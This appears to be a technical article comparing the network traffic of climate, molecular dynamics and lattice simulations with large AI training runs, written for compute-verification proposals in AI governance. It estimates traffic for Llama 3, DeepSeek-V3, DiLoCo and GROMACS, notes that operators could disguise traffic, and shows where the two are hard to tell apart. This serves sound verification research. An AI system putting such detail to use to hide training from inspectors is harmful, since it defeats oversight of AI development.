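# How the network traffic of climate, molecular dynamics and lattice simulations compares with that of AI training

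## What an observer of the interconnect can see

Training a large AI model runs on much the same machines as simulating the climate, a protein or a proton. Both need accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do most of the arithmetic, sometimes thousands of them. Both also need an interconnect, the links and switches that carry data between accelerators, within a server or rack and between them. Neither job fits on one chip, so each accelerator computes its share, swaps results with others and repeats. The swaps leave traces in the network equipment, and several AI governance proposals would have an inspector or a cloud provider use those traces to find undeclared training runs.

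### Why anyone would check the network

Some rules on AI apply above a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation or computing capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures reported by developers. A treaty between rivals would need more than self-reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes among the requirements a check that known AI data centres have no undeclared large-scale uses, meaning uses of thousands of chips for several months.

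Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for such readings. Network traffic should hold more information, because it depends on how the programmers divided the work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) list the bandwidth in use between servers among the data that cloud providers already collect. They think a customer could disguise the traffic pattern, possibly making the work substantially less efficient.

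Two related proposals also involve the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the boundary of the data centre that hashes and timestamps whatever enters or leaves, for later comparison with the declared work. This traffic reveals little about the kind of job inside, because training runs and simulations can both go for long stretches with little outside contact. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting interconnect bandwidth, which might block large training runs while still allowing finished models to be served, but simulations need that bandwidth too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how restrictions in networking equipment could spare work unrelated to AI.

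Of the jobs that are not AI training, a simulation is probably the most likely to be mistaken for it. The load from serving a finished model rises and falls with user demand. In a simulation, an accelerator cannot start the next step until others have delivered their results, so the network alternates between quiet and bursts. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), an expired draft for the internet's standards body, describes AI traffic in nearly the same terms, as an "on-off" pattern in which a few large flows start together. A simulation can also occupy its machines for days or weeks, repeating the same pattern of communication. NERSC's *Design Forward*, a collection of communication records from a US supercomputing centre dating from about 2014, covers eleven scientific codes and extracts of codes. To save space, its detailed records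 hold a single iteration, meant to be read as one cycle of a repeating pattern.

Heim and colleagues expect that observable properties will usually distinguish scientific computing from AI. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the classification leads to a report to a regulator.

### Ranks, messages and collectives

A parallel job consists of cooperating processes called ranks, usually one per accelerator. In a job with four ranks, numbered 0 to 3, if rank 0 sends a block of data to rank 1, that is a point-to-point message. An operation in which a whole group of ranks takes part is a collective. Two collectives matter most here.

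In an all-reduce, the ranks combine their values or arrays, usually by summing, and all receive the result. If four ranks hold 3, 5, 2 and 6, each ends up with 16. In an all-to-all, every rank sends a different piece of data to every other rank. Suppose each of the four ranks holds one row of a four-by-four table. Rank 0 keeps its first entry and sends its second to rank 1, its third to rank 2 and its fourth to rank 3. The other ranks distribute their entries the same way. After twelve messages, each rank holds a column instead of a row.

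The network usually carries a collective as transfers between pairs of ranks, which the communication library chooses. For an all-reduce of one number across four ranks, the library may use two rounds, in which 0 swaps with 1 and 2 with 3, then 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. For a large array, it may arrange the ranks in a ring in which each sends only to the next. Each of N ranks then sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the array, which is 1.5 times for four ranks and nearly twice for a thousand. To an observer of the network, the ring looks rather like an exchange between neighbours. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, stresses the difference between the payload, which is the size of the data a program needs to share, and the traffic on the wire, which also depends on the algorithm and the layout of the network.

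### Three kinds of simulation

Climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculate how wind, temperature, moisture and currents change over successive time steps. The US Department of Energy's Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM) couples separate models of atmosphere, ocean, sea ice, land and rivers. Each rank handles a patch of the globe. To calculate how air moves between cells, a rank needs the current values just beyond the edge of its patch, which the ranks handling adjacent patches send. This swap is called a halo exchange, and each time step contains several. Cloud and radiation calculations mostly involve the column of air above a single cell, so they need hardly any messages. To follow fast surface waves, the ocean model takes many short sub-steps, each with its own small exchange. At longer intervals, the component models pass fields such as sea-surface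 temperature to one another.

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move under the forces between them. Two widely used programs for it are GROMACS and LAMMPS. A time step in a protein simulation typically covers about 2 femtoseconds, so a microsecond of motion takes 500 million steps. Each rank handles a box of space and the atoms in it. It receives the positions of atoms outside the box that are within range of the short-range forces (about a nanometre), computes the forces and moves its own atoms. Occasionally it transfers atoms that have left its box to other ranks. Electrical forces reach much further. To compute them, GROMACS uses particle-mesh Ewald (PME), which spreads the charges over a grid and applies Fourier transforms, and LAMMPS has a similar method. A three-dimensional Fourier transform needs complete lines of the grid in each direction in turn. No rank holds all of them,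 so the ranks redistribute the grid through an all-to-all. Simulations of uncharged atoms, such as many models of metals, skip this part.

Lattice simulations compute fields on a lattice, a grid of points in four-dimensional space-time. Here the term mainly means lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates how quarks and gluons behave inside particles such as the proton. Programs such as MILC and Chroma spend much of their time solving very large systems of linear equations by successive approximation, so the repeating unit is a solver iteration rather than a time step. In each iteration, a rank combines the value at each of its points with the values at the eight nearest points, two along each of the four directions, which requires a halo exchange with up to eight other ranks. All ranks then use an all-reduce of a few bytes to sum a few numbers over the entire lattice and determine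 the next correction.

### Where the observer stands

A byte counter on a network card gives the least detail. The card keeps running totals of the bytes and packets that pass through it, and monitoring software reads them at intervals. The difference between two readings gives a mean rate, but doesn't show which machines exchanged the data or how large the messages were. Networks split long messages into packets of at most a few kilobytes, so an average packet size far below that limit suggests many short messages. The readings also don't show how traffic varied between them. If a hypothetical training run sends at 40 gigabytes per second for 2 seconds in every 10, and a simulation sends at the same rate for 2 milliseconds in every 10, a counter read once a minute shows 8 gigabytes per second for both.

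An observer can learn a good deal more from flow records, in which a switch or network card logs who sent how much data to whom and when. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to diagnose slow training jobs from records that give each flow's start time, source, destination, size and duration, and the switches on its path. Whether a flow's size is also the size of a message depends on how the collecting software divides the traffic, since it may combine successive messages between the same two cards. In that paper's data, the divisions were fine enough to show a constant flow size between accelerators that hold successive layers of a model.

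O'Gara and colleagues note that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so an observer has to combine records from many of them. Jiang and colleagues group any two accelerators that exchange a flow into the same cluster, and a minute of data is enough for them to recover whole jobs. This works because accelerators exchange data only with others in their own job, which is equally true of simulations.

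Copying the content as well would reveal more, but a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues conclude that an observer would have to keep only a small sample of the data or process it on the spot.

Software on the machine itself gives the fullest account of a simulation's communication. Most simulation codes communicate through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of library calls, and a logging tool can record each call. NERSC used two such tools, DUMPI, which records every message, and IPM, which summarizes the whole job and averages or bins some of the data. Complete logs can be very large. A particle-transport code on 1,008 ranks produced 4.8 terabytes in a setting that splits its traffic into very many small messages. An MPI log also records library calls rather than the resulting network transfers,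 so an all-reduce appears as one call with one size, however many transfers the library makes to carry it out. It misses traffic sent through other libraries, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, which training programs mostly use for their bulk traffic and some GPU simulations use for part of theirs. Above all, logging requires the cooperation of whoever runs the program, so MPI logs are good for learning what simulations do but much less useful to an inspector who distrusts the operator.

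| Observation point | Message size | Partner | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte counter on a network card | No, apart from a hint in the average packet size | No | As fine as the interval between readings |
| Flow record at a switch | Yes, if the records keep successive messages apart | Yes, for traffic that crosses the switch | Start and duration of each flow |
| Log of MPI calls | Yes, as payload | Yes for point-to-point messages; the group for a collective | Time of each call, unless the tool only summarises |

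Some traffic never reaches the switches of the wider network because accelerators in one server exchange data over their own links (NVLink, in NVIDIA's machines). In some newer racks, those links connect 72 accelerators. Jiang and colleagues could not see the traffic inside a machine and had to fill the gap with the provider's map of which accelerator sits where. An observer of the wider network can also miss much of a simulation's traffic. Suppose each accelerator simulates a cube of space and exchanges data across its six faces. If a server holds eight of these cubes in a two-by-two-by-two block, three of each cube's faces touch another cube in the same server, so half the halo traffic stays inside. If a rack holds 72 in a three-by-four-by-six block, only 108 of the 432 faces are on the outside, so the wider network carries a quarter of the traffic. Both figures are estimates that assume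 ideal placement and ignore edges and corners.

Baker and colleagues judge that tapping the links between chips would be very difficult, because the links run at terabytes per second and NVLink is proprietary. Counters on the chip are a partial substitute. Ansari reports that NVIDIA's H100 already tracks its NVLink bandwidth, which shows how much data moves but not which chips exchange it.

### Five features for the comparison

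Simulation and training can differ in message size, in who talks to whom, in period, in mean rate and in regularity.

Message size is the number of bytes that one rank sends to another in a single transfer. *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark suite for collectives, puts transfers in scientific computing at hundreds of megabytes to tens of gigabytes each, but that range may well refer to whole collectives, and a switch would record far smaller messages. For example, one of NERSC's test cases is a Fourier transform on a grid of 1,000 points a side, over 1,024 ranks in 32 rows and 32 columns. Assuming 16 bytes per point, for double-precision complex numbers, the whole grid comes to 16 gigabytes, which fits the range. But each rank holds only about 16 megabytes and splits that among the 32 ranks of its row, so a single message is about half a megabyte. In the largest case, with 4,608 points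 a side and 99,856 ranks, each rank holds the same amount, but the message shrinks to about 50 kilobytes.

An observer can see which ranks communicate with each other. In NERSC's halo-exchange code, each rank communicates with 27 neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, regardless of the job's size. In the largest Fourier transform, each rank has 315 partners in its row and 315 in its column.

The period is the time the traffic pattern takes to repeat. It may be the length of a time step, a solver iteration or, in AI training, a training step (one update of the model's weights after a batch of data). Periods can nest, as an ocean model's sub-steps do within a longer step. The mean rate is the number of bytes per second an accelerator sends, averaged over many periods. It is the only feature that even a basic byte counter measures directly.

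Regularity is how closely one period resembles the next in volume, partners and spacing. Jiang and colleagues' method relies on training traffic being regular, with fixed partners and a steady cycle. A simulation on a fixed grid has both. Other simulations are less regular. In molecular dynamics, message sizes drift a little as atoms cross from box to box. Codes that refine their grid change partners as they run, a pattern that NERSC describes as irregular but sparse. Regular traffic is therefore hardly evidence of training, though irregular traffic may count as some evidence against it.

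## The traffic of a large training run

We can quantify these features for AI training by following the data through a single training step. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing large arrays of adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. Training measures the error in these predictions and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

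A training step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of tokens goes through the layers from first to last. Between layers, each token is represented by a list of numbers, called its activations, whose length is the model's width. After the last layer, the program compares the predictions with the real text and starts the backward pass. This runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed a little. In gradient synchronisation, ranks that processed different parts of the batch then add up their gradients. Finally, in the weight update, the optimiser (the rule that converts gradients into changes) adjusts the weights.

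On a single accelerator, all of this happens in local memory. Network traffic arises when programmers divide the work among accelerators, which they can do in several ways. Data parallelism gives different data to accelerators, or groups of accelerators, that hold the same model, so it mainly causes traffic when they synchronise. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different accelerators, so activations cross the network in the forward pass and gradients cross it in the other direction in the backward pass. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across accelerators, which then have to exchange data within every layer in both passes. Mixture-of-experts models add an all-to-all exchange in both passes. The weight update needs no communication unless the ranks divide it too, as they generally do in large runs.

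The model's design and the layout of the job determine the traffic volumes, so these can be calculated without measuring them. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the traffic for three GPT-type models with 39 to 145 billion weights and reports measurements that agree closely with the predictions.

### Ring all-reduce

In plain data parallelism, every accelerator holds the whole model and ends its backward pass with a gradient for every weight, so the array to combine across accelerators is as large as the model. Avesani and colleagues work through a small example with a GPT-2-like model of 128 million weights on eight accelerators. At 2 bytes per gradient, each accelerator contributes an array of 256 megabytes. Each accelerator processes two smaller batches before every update and adds up the gradients locally, so the array crosses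 the network once per training step instead of twice.

The usual way to combine large arrays is a ring, which *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) illustrates with four workers. Ranks 0 to 3 each cut their array into four chunks, A, B, C and D. In the first round, rank 0 sends its A to rank 1, rank 1 sends its B to rank 2, rank 2 sends its C to rank 3, and rank 3 sends its D to rank 0. Rank 1 adds its own A to the one it received and sends the sum to rank 2 in the second round. Rank 2 adds its A and sends the result to rank 3 in the third round, where rank 3 adds its own to complete the total of A. The other chunks travel the same way, so rank 0 ends up with the total of B, rank 1 with that of C and rank 2 with that of D. In three more rounds, the ranks pass the totals round the ring, without further adding, until every rank has all four.

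Counting the rounds gives the volume mentioned earlier. Call the size of the array G and the number of ranks N. As *T3* (2024) sets out, the summing half takes N − 1 rounds and the distributing half another N − 1. In each round a rank sends one chunk of size G/N. Altogether it sends

2(N − 1) × G/N = 2(N − 1)/N × G.

Each of the eight accelerators above sends 1.75 times 256 megabytes, or 448 megabytes, per step. With 128 ranks, the factor is 1.98. Adding ranks to the ring hardly changes how much each one sends, but it makes the chunks smaller and increases the number of rounds.

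In a ring, each rank sends to the same successor and receives from the same predecessor in every round, so the network traffic looks like an exchange between fixed neighbours. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying NCCL* that NVIDIA's library assigns each rank's neighbours when a job starts and reuses them for all later collectives. The library can also replace the ring with a pair of binary trees, in which partial sums move up towards a root and totals move back down. A rank that has children in one tree has none in the other, so each rank communicates with a fixed set of at most four others: a parent and two children in one tree and a parent in the other.

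The chunks in this derivation may differ from the transfers that a switch records. NCCL splits a collective over several parallel channels and feeds the network card through buffers of 512 kibibytes, so it sends a chunk of several megabytes in pieces. For very small arrays, it may use a protocol that attaches a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the number of bytes sent.

### Sharded data parallelism

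Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every rank stores the same weights, summed gradients and optimiser data. Sharded data parallelism removes some of this duplication by updating the weights between the two halves of the ring all-reduce.

The first half of an all-reduce, on its own, is a reduce-scatter, which leaves each rank with the complete gradient for one Nth of the weights. The rank updates only those weights, so it only has to store the optimiser data for them. The second half, an all-gather, then circulates the updated weights until every rank has the full set. In each half, a rank sends (N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient or weight array, so the total is the same as for an all-reduce if gradients and weights take the same number of bytes. Often the sizes differ. With 4-byte gradients and 2-byte weights, a rank sends nearly 6 bytes per weight in each step, compared with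 nearly 8 for an all-reduce of 4-byte gradients.

Programmers can also divide the stored weights among the ranks. Each rank must then collect a layer's weights from the others before computing with them, and if it discards them after the forward pass, it must collect them again for the backward pass. This adds an extra all-gather, which may recur for every portion of the batch.

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains why Meta decided against this for its largest model and used pipeline parallelism instead. In the forward pass, each weight is 2 bytes and is used in two arithmetic operations per token. With one sequence of 8,192 tokens per accelerator, that makes about 8,000 operations for each byte fetched. But an H100 accelerator can perform almost 20,000 operations in the time its network card takes to receive a byte, so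 fetching the weights would take more than twice as long as the arithmetic.

### Pipeline messages

In a pipeline, an accelerator that has finished its layers sends the activations for all the tokens it has just processed to the accelerator with the next layers. The size of the message is

tokens × width × bytes per number.

In the backward pass, a message of the same size carries the gradients of those activations back. For Avesani and colleagues' small model, with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a width of 768 and 2 bytes per number, each message is 50 megabytes. Message size does not depend on the number of layers, so an observer cannot infer the size of the model from it.

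The program splits the batch into micro-batches and sends them through the pipeline one after another, because most accelerators would sit idle if the whole batch moved through at once. This leaves the total traffic unchanged but makes the messages smaller and more frequent. With m micro-batches, an accelerator in the middle of a simple pipeline sends m messages forward and m back in each training step.

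Many programs also interleave the layers. Each accelerator then holds several pieces of the model, each a single layer or short run of layers from a different depth, and each micro-batch passes through the row of accelerators several times. With m micro-batches and v pieces per accelerator, each accelerator sends about 2 × m × v messages per step. Interleaving shortens the idle time but multiplies the traffic by v.

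### Tensor parallelism and experts

Tensor parallelism divides the multiplications inside a layer among a group of accelerators. Each accelerator computes part of the result for the same tokens, and the group has to combine the parts before it can continue. Avesani and colleagues count two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each on an array as large as a full pipeline message. If the all-reduces again use a ring, each of the t accelerators in the group sends 4 × 2(t − 1)/t times the size of that array for each layer and micro-batch.

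In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-type models, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of all bytes transferred. Computation mostly has to wait for these exchanges, so operators normally keep each tensor-parallel group inside one server, where the links are fastest. The great majority of the traffic then never reaches the network switches.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large blocks inside its layers with many alternative blocks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Under expert parallelism the experts sit on different accelerators. Each rank sends its tokens' activations to the ranks with the chosen experts (the dispatch) and afterwards gets the results back (the return). Both are all-to-alls. If a rank holds T tokens, the router picks k experts for each, the group has R ranks and the experts are equally popular, the rank sends

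k × T × width × bytes per number × (R − 1)/R

in the dispatch, and 1/(R − 1) of that to each partner. The return is as large, and the backward pass repeats both, which makes four all-to-alls per layer and micro-batch.

This is an upper estimate, because a token whose chosen experts share an accelerator needs to go there only once. *Inference economics of language models* (2025), which covers serving rather than training, finds that when a token uses many more experts than there are ranks, dispatch and return together move no more data than one tensor-parallel all-reduce. When there are many more ranks than chosen experts, adding ranks no longer increases the volume, as one would expect from the factor (R − 1)/R.

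Expert traffic is less regular than the rest because the router chooses experts separately for each token. But when Li and colleagues recorded the four all-to-alls of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights, they found that these repeated or mirrored one another. What rank 3 sent to rank 5 in the dispatch came back from rank 5 in the return, and the backward pass repeated the pattern of the forward pass. The traffic should also become more even as training proceeds, because the training procedure rewards the router for using all experts about equally.

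### Llama 3 405B in numbers

Avesani and colleagues complain that reports on recent models tend to leave out how the developers divided the work and what network they used. Llama 3 405B is no longer new, but it is still the best case to calculate with because Meta published nearly everything an estimate needs, partly in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and partly in Chu and colleagues' paper.

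The model has 405 billion weights in 126 layers, with a width of 16,384. For the main part of training, Meta used 16,384 H100 accelerators in tensor groups of 8 and pipelines of 16. One copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 16 = 128 accelerators, and 128 copies ran in parallel (the two numbers match by coincidence). Each training step processed 2,048 sequences, 16 per copy, of 8,192 tokens each, or about 16.8 million tokens in all. Each accelerator achieved 400 trillion operations per second and had a network connection of 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second.

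**Gradients and weights.** Each accelerator holds 405 billion / 128 = 3.16 billion weights. Meta summed the gradients as 4-byte numbers, or 12.7 gigabytes per accelerator, and stored the weights as 2-byte numbers, or 6.3 gigabytes. It used sharded data parallelism but kept the weights in memory between the forward and backward passes, so each step needs one reduce-scatter for the gradients and one all-gather for the weights. An accelerator sends 127/128 of the data in each operation, which comes to 12.6 gigabytes of gradients and 6.3 gigabytes of weights, or 18.8 gigabytes in total.

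**Step time.** The whole run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 2.4 trillion operations per token. A step of 16.8 million tokens therefore took 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. The cluster performed 16,384 × 400 trillion = 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so each step lasted about 6.2 seconds.

**Pipeline messages.** If a micro-batch is one sequence, its activations come to 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 268 megabytes. The eight accelerators of a tensor group could each send all of this or only an eighth, about 34 megabytes. The smaller figure looks more likely because Chu and colleagues describe the exchanges within the group as all-gathers and reduce-scatters, which normally leave each accelerator with an eighth of the activations between operations. They also say data-parallel and pipeline traffic are comparable in volume, which fits the smaller figure better.

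Meta interleaved the layers one at a time, which gives 128 pieces including the input and output blocks, or eight per accelerator. With 16 micro-batches, eight pieces and two directions, there are about 256 messages per accelerator in each step. At 34 megabytes each, they total 8.6 gigabytes.

**Tensor parallelism** makes each accelerator send about 237 gigabytes per step, all of it over the links inside the server. Each accelerator runs 16 micro-batches per step through just under eight layers on average. For each micro-batch, every layer requires four all-reduces of 268 megabytes across a group of eight accelerators.

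| Traffic | Partners | Size of one transfer | Sent per accelerator and step | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reduce-scatter | 2 ring neighbours | 12 MB | 12.6 GB | 2.0 GB/s |
| Weight all-gather | the same 2 | 6 MB | 6.3 GB | 1.0 GB/s |
| Pipeline messages | 2 pipeline neighbours | 34 MB | 8.6 GB | 1.4 GB/s |
| Total on the wider network | 4 | | 27 GB | 4.4 GB/s |
| Tensor parallelism, inside the server | 7 others | 34 MB | 237 GB | 38 GB/s |

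All the traffic figures here are estimates that assume ring algorithms and weights spread evenly over the accelerators. The sizes of the ring transfers also assume a separate exchange for each layer. The input text adds little traffic, because at 4 bytes per token a step needs 67 megabytes for the entire cluster. If each accelerator sent the full 268 megabytes to its pipeline neighbour, the pipeline traffic would rise to 69 gigabytes and the mean rate on the wider network to 14 gigabytes per second.

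An accelerator in one of the largest training runs of its time therefore used, on average, about 9% of its network connection's capacity and exchanged data over that connection with four others. Tensor parallelism accounts for roughly 90% of all bytes, a lower share than in Li and colleagues' tests, probably partly because only 16 micro-batches share each exchange of gradients.

The network can matter to a training run even when average traffic is low. Li and colleagues also examined five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 accelerators, in which communication took up as much as 20% to 55% of a step, depending on the model. Meta reduced the time lost to communication by running most of the gradient and weight exchange during computation, which also spreads the traffic over more of the step. But Jiang and colleagues still found data-parallel traffic at the end of every training step on the platform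 they studied, and used it to mark the boundaries between steps.

The sizes in a flow record from this cluster would differ from those in the table. Meta's communication library opened 16 flows between each pair of accelerators, instead of one, so that the switches could spread the load over several paths. An observer who treated each flow as one message would get the sizes wrong by a factor of up to 16.

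The mean rate also varied over the run. For the first 2.87 trillion tokens, Meta used batches of half the final size or less. On the same number of accelerators, a batch half the size takes about half as long, but the gradients and weights stay the same size, so the traffic from them would double to about 6 gigabytes per second. Meta also increased the number of accelerators over time, which would have offset some of this. Over weeks, interruptions lower the average a little. Meta counted 466 in 54 days and still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training.

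### What changed in later training

The first change came near the end of the same run, when Meta lengthened the sequences in stages to 131,072 tokens, too long for one tensor group to handle. It split each sequence across 16 groups, a technique called context parallelism. Each layer uses intermediate results called keys and values from the whole sequence, so the 16 groups gather these from one another over the wider network. In Llama 3 the keys and values are small, each a sixteenth of the model's width. Even so, the gathering and the matching exchange in the backward pass add an estimated 16 gigabytes per accelerator per step, assuming 2 bytes per number and again 16 micro-batches.

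The gradient traffic does not change. The number of data-parallel groups falls from 128 to 8, but the 16 parts of each sequence use the same weights, so their gradients must be combined too, which again gives 8 × 16 = 128 sets of gradients to combine. An observer who had learnt this job's traffic pattern would have seen it gain a new component even though the model and its owner stayed the same.

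A larger change is the spread of mixture-of-experts models. Meta avoided the design for Llama 3 because it considered an ordinary model more stable to train. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model without tensor parallelism and spread the experts over 64 accelerators in eight servers. This moved the heaviest traffic from inside the server, where no switch records it, to the wider network.

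The report's totals allow an estimate of this traffic. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million accelerator-hours, or about 1,540 tokens per second for each accelerator. Every token passes through 58 expert layers. In each layer, it is sent to at most four servers as 7,168 numbers of 1 byte each and returns as the same number of 2-byte values. This happens once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, so each token generates at most 4 × 7,168 × 3 × 2 = 172 kilobytes per layer. The upper limit is therefore roughly 15 gigabytes per second for each accelerator, compared with an estimated total of 4.4 gigabytes per second for Llama 3 on the wider network. If each token's eight experts had been on eight different servers and all values had taken 2 bytes, the upper limit would have been about 41 gigabytes per second.

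### Low-communication training

Everything so far assumes that the copies of the model synchronise at every step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which the copies synchronise less often, so groups of accelerators can sit in different places with only slow connections between them.

Each group holds a complete copy of the model and starts from the same weights. It trains by itself on its own share of the data for a few hundred steps (500 in the original version), then calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point. The groups average these differences with an all-reduce, and a second optimiser applies the average to the old starting point to produce a new one for every group. Each exchange is about as large as a normal gradient synchronisation but happens 500 times less often.

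The effect on the mean rate is much larger for traffic between groups than for an accelerator's total traffic. In the Llama 3 configuration, if each of the 128 copies is its own group, which is an extreme case, an accelerator sends 2 × 127/128 × 12.7 = 25 gigabytes every 500 steps, or 52 minutes, assuming 4-byte numbers. That averages 8 megabytes per second, compared with the 3 gigabytes per second that gradients and weights needed before. The pipeline messages inside each copy continue as before, so the accelerator's total drops only from 4.4 to 1.4 gigabytes per second.

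Suppose the operator divides the same cluster over eight sites, each with 2,048 accelerators and 16 copies, and the copies within a site still synchronise at every step. The average traffic on each accelerator's network card barely changes, at about 4.2 gigabytes per second. For each exchange between sites, one site has to send 2 × 7/8 × 1.62 terabytes, or 2.8 terabytes. Exchanging at every step would require about 450 gigabytes per second from each site. Exchanging every 500 steps requires only 0.9 gigabytes per second, less than a single accelerator sends inside the site.

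These figures assume that the method works for a model this large with 500 steps between exchanges. The experiments that introduced it used models with at most 400 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 has. Streaming DiLoCo, a successor from 2025, exchanges the weights one portion at a time and reduces each number sent to 4 bits. In the example, this would lower the average traffic between sites to about 0.1 gigabytes per second and replace the large exchange every 52 minutes with a series of smaller ones.

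## Halo exchange compared with pipeline traffic

In a halo exchange, as in a pipeline, a rank sends intermediate results to fixed neighbours that need them to continue, and the message sizes repeat throughout the job. The size of a pipeline message depends on the number of tokens in a micro-batch and the width of the model, while that of a halo message depends on how finely the job divides the simulated space.

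### Surface and volume

Suppose a rank handles a cube of L × L × L cells and needs a halo h cells deep on every side. Its computation grows with the volume of the cube, L³. The halo is the shell around the cube:

(L + 2h)³ − L³ = 6hL² + 12h²L + 8h³.

If the cube is much wider than the halo is deep, the first term, which counts the six faces, makes up nearly the whole sum. The halo then grows with the cube's surface area, and its ratio to the computation is about 6h/L. A cube 100 cells on a side with a halo one cell deep has a million cells to compute and about 60,000 to receive, about 6% as many.

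In strong scaling, the operator spreads the same problem over more ranks. With eight times as many ranks, each cube shrinks to 50 cells a side. This cuts a rank's computation to an eighth but its halo only to a quarter, so the ratio doubles to 12%. In general, with N times as many ranks, the computation per rank falls by a factor of N and the halo by a factor of N^(2/3). In weak scaling, the problem grows with the number of ranks, so the cubes and their messages stay the same size.

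Nansamba, Namugwanya and colleagues (2025) measured both cases in *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns*. When they ran Laghos, a gas-dynamics code, on a problem of fixed size and raised the number of processes from 112 to 896, the average message shrank from about 1,260 to 296 bytes. This is a factor of 4.3, compared with the 8^(2/3) = 4 that the formula predicts for cubes. With Kripke, a particle-transport code, they let the problem grow with the number of processes, and the average message stayed at about 22 kilobytes from 64 processes to 512.

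The shape of the pieces also affects halo traffic. *TempLat* (2026), which presents a code for three-dimensional lattice simulations, reports that halo communication per lattice point rose even under weak scaling, growing at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of ranks. One would expect this growth if the program cut the lattice along only two of its three directions, because the pieces would become longer and thinner as the lattice grew.

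Unlike halo messages, pipeline messages stay the same size when an operator spreads the same layers over more accelerators. Each accelerator then does less computation between messages.

### The staged exchange in GROMACS

In GROMACS, the halo consists of atoms instead of cells. A rank may compute the force between two atoms that both belong to other ranks, so it only needs halo atoms from one side in each direction. The exchange takes place in three phases:

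1. In the z phase, each rank sends the coordinates of the atoms near its lower z face to the rank below.
2. In the y phase, it does the same at its lower y face, and includes any atoms near that face that it has just received in the z phase.
3. In the x phase, it sends the atoms near its lower x face, including any it received in the first two phases.

The coordinates of atoms near an edge or corner thus reach diagonal neighbours through intermediate ranks, and three messages replace seven. Each rank then computes the forces on its own atoms and on the halo atoms. It returns the forces on the halo atoms along the same route in reverse order (x, y, z), and the owners add them to their totals. In each time step, a rank sends six messages, three with coordinates and three with forces. In a large job it has six partners, two along each axis.

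*Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign meant to shorten the delays in this procedure. In the MPI version, the host processor has to wait for the accelerator to pack the data before it can start each message, and the phases run one after another. The new version uses NVSHMEM, an NVIDIA library that lets a program running on one accelerator write directly into the memory of another. A single program on the accelerator handles all three phases at once. It packs the rank's own atoms immediately and waits only for the atoms it has to forward. Between servers, each phase's data still goes out as one transfer, so sufficiently detailed flow records would show its size.

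The tests ran the design on 8 to 1,152 H100 accelerators, four per server, with mixtures of water and ethanol. They used a simplified treatment of the electrical forces that avoids PME, so the results concern only halo traffic. The design was 17% faster than MPI for 720,000 atoms on 32 accelerators, up to 30% faster for 5.76 million atoms on 512, and 13% faster for 23 million on 1,152. For large problems on few accelerators, MPI was 1–3% faster.

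Doijade and colleagues found that strong scaling peaks near 20,000 atoms per accelerator, because an H100 with fewer atoms has too little work to keep it busy. At that point, a time step takes only 100 to 200 microseconds, and a message is about as small as an efficient GROMACS run on H100s will produce.

Its size can be estimated from the density of the liquid. At about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, roughly that of water, 20,000 atoms fill a cube 5.85 nanometres wide. If the halo is 1.3 nanometres deep and each atom requires three 4-byte numbers, the z phase sends a slab of 5.85 × 5.85 × 1.3 cubic nanometres, containing about 4,400 atoms, or 53 kilobytes of data. The forwarded atoms increase this to 65 kilobytes in the y phase and 80 in the x phase. A rank receives about 16,500 halo atoms in total, or 83% as many as it owns. At 1.44 million atoms per accelerator, the other end of the tested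 range, the same calculation gives 17%.

### Nearly the same mean rate

On 1,152 accelerators, the simulation of 23 million atoms covered 716 nanoseconds of motion per day. If each time step represents 2 femtoseconds, the simulation ran 358 million steps a day, or one every 241 microseconds. Each accelerator sends six messages per step, totaling about 400 kilobytes, so it sends an estimated 1.6 gigabytes per second. In the run with 720,000 atoms on 32 accelerators, each step took about 157 microseconds, and the same method gives 2.7 gigabytes per second.

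In the Llama 3 example, each accelerator sent an estimated 1.4 gigabytes per second in pipeline messages, nearly equal to the estimate for GROMACS halo exchange. A pipeline message of 34 megabytes is about 500 times as large as an average GROMACS message, but GROMACS sends about 25,000 messages per second, compared with about 41 for the pipeline.

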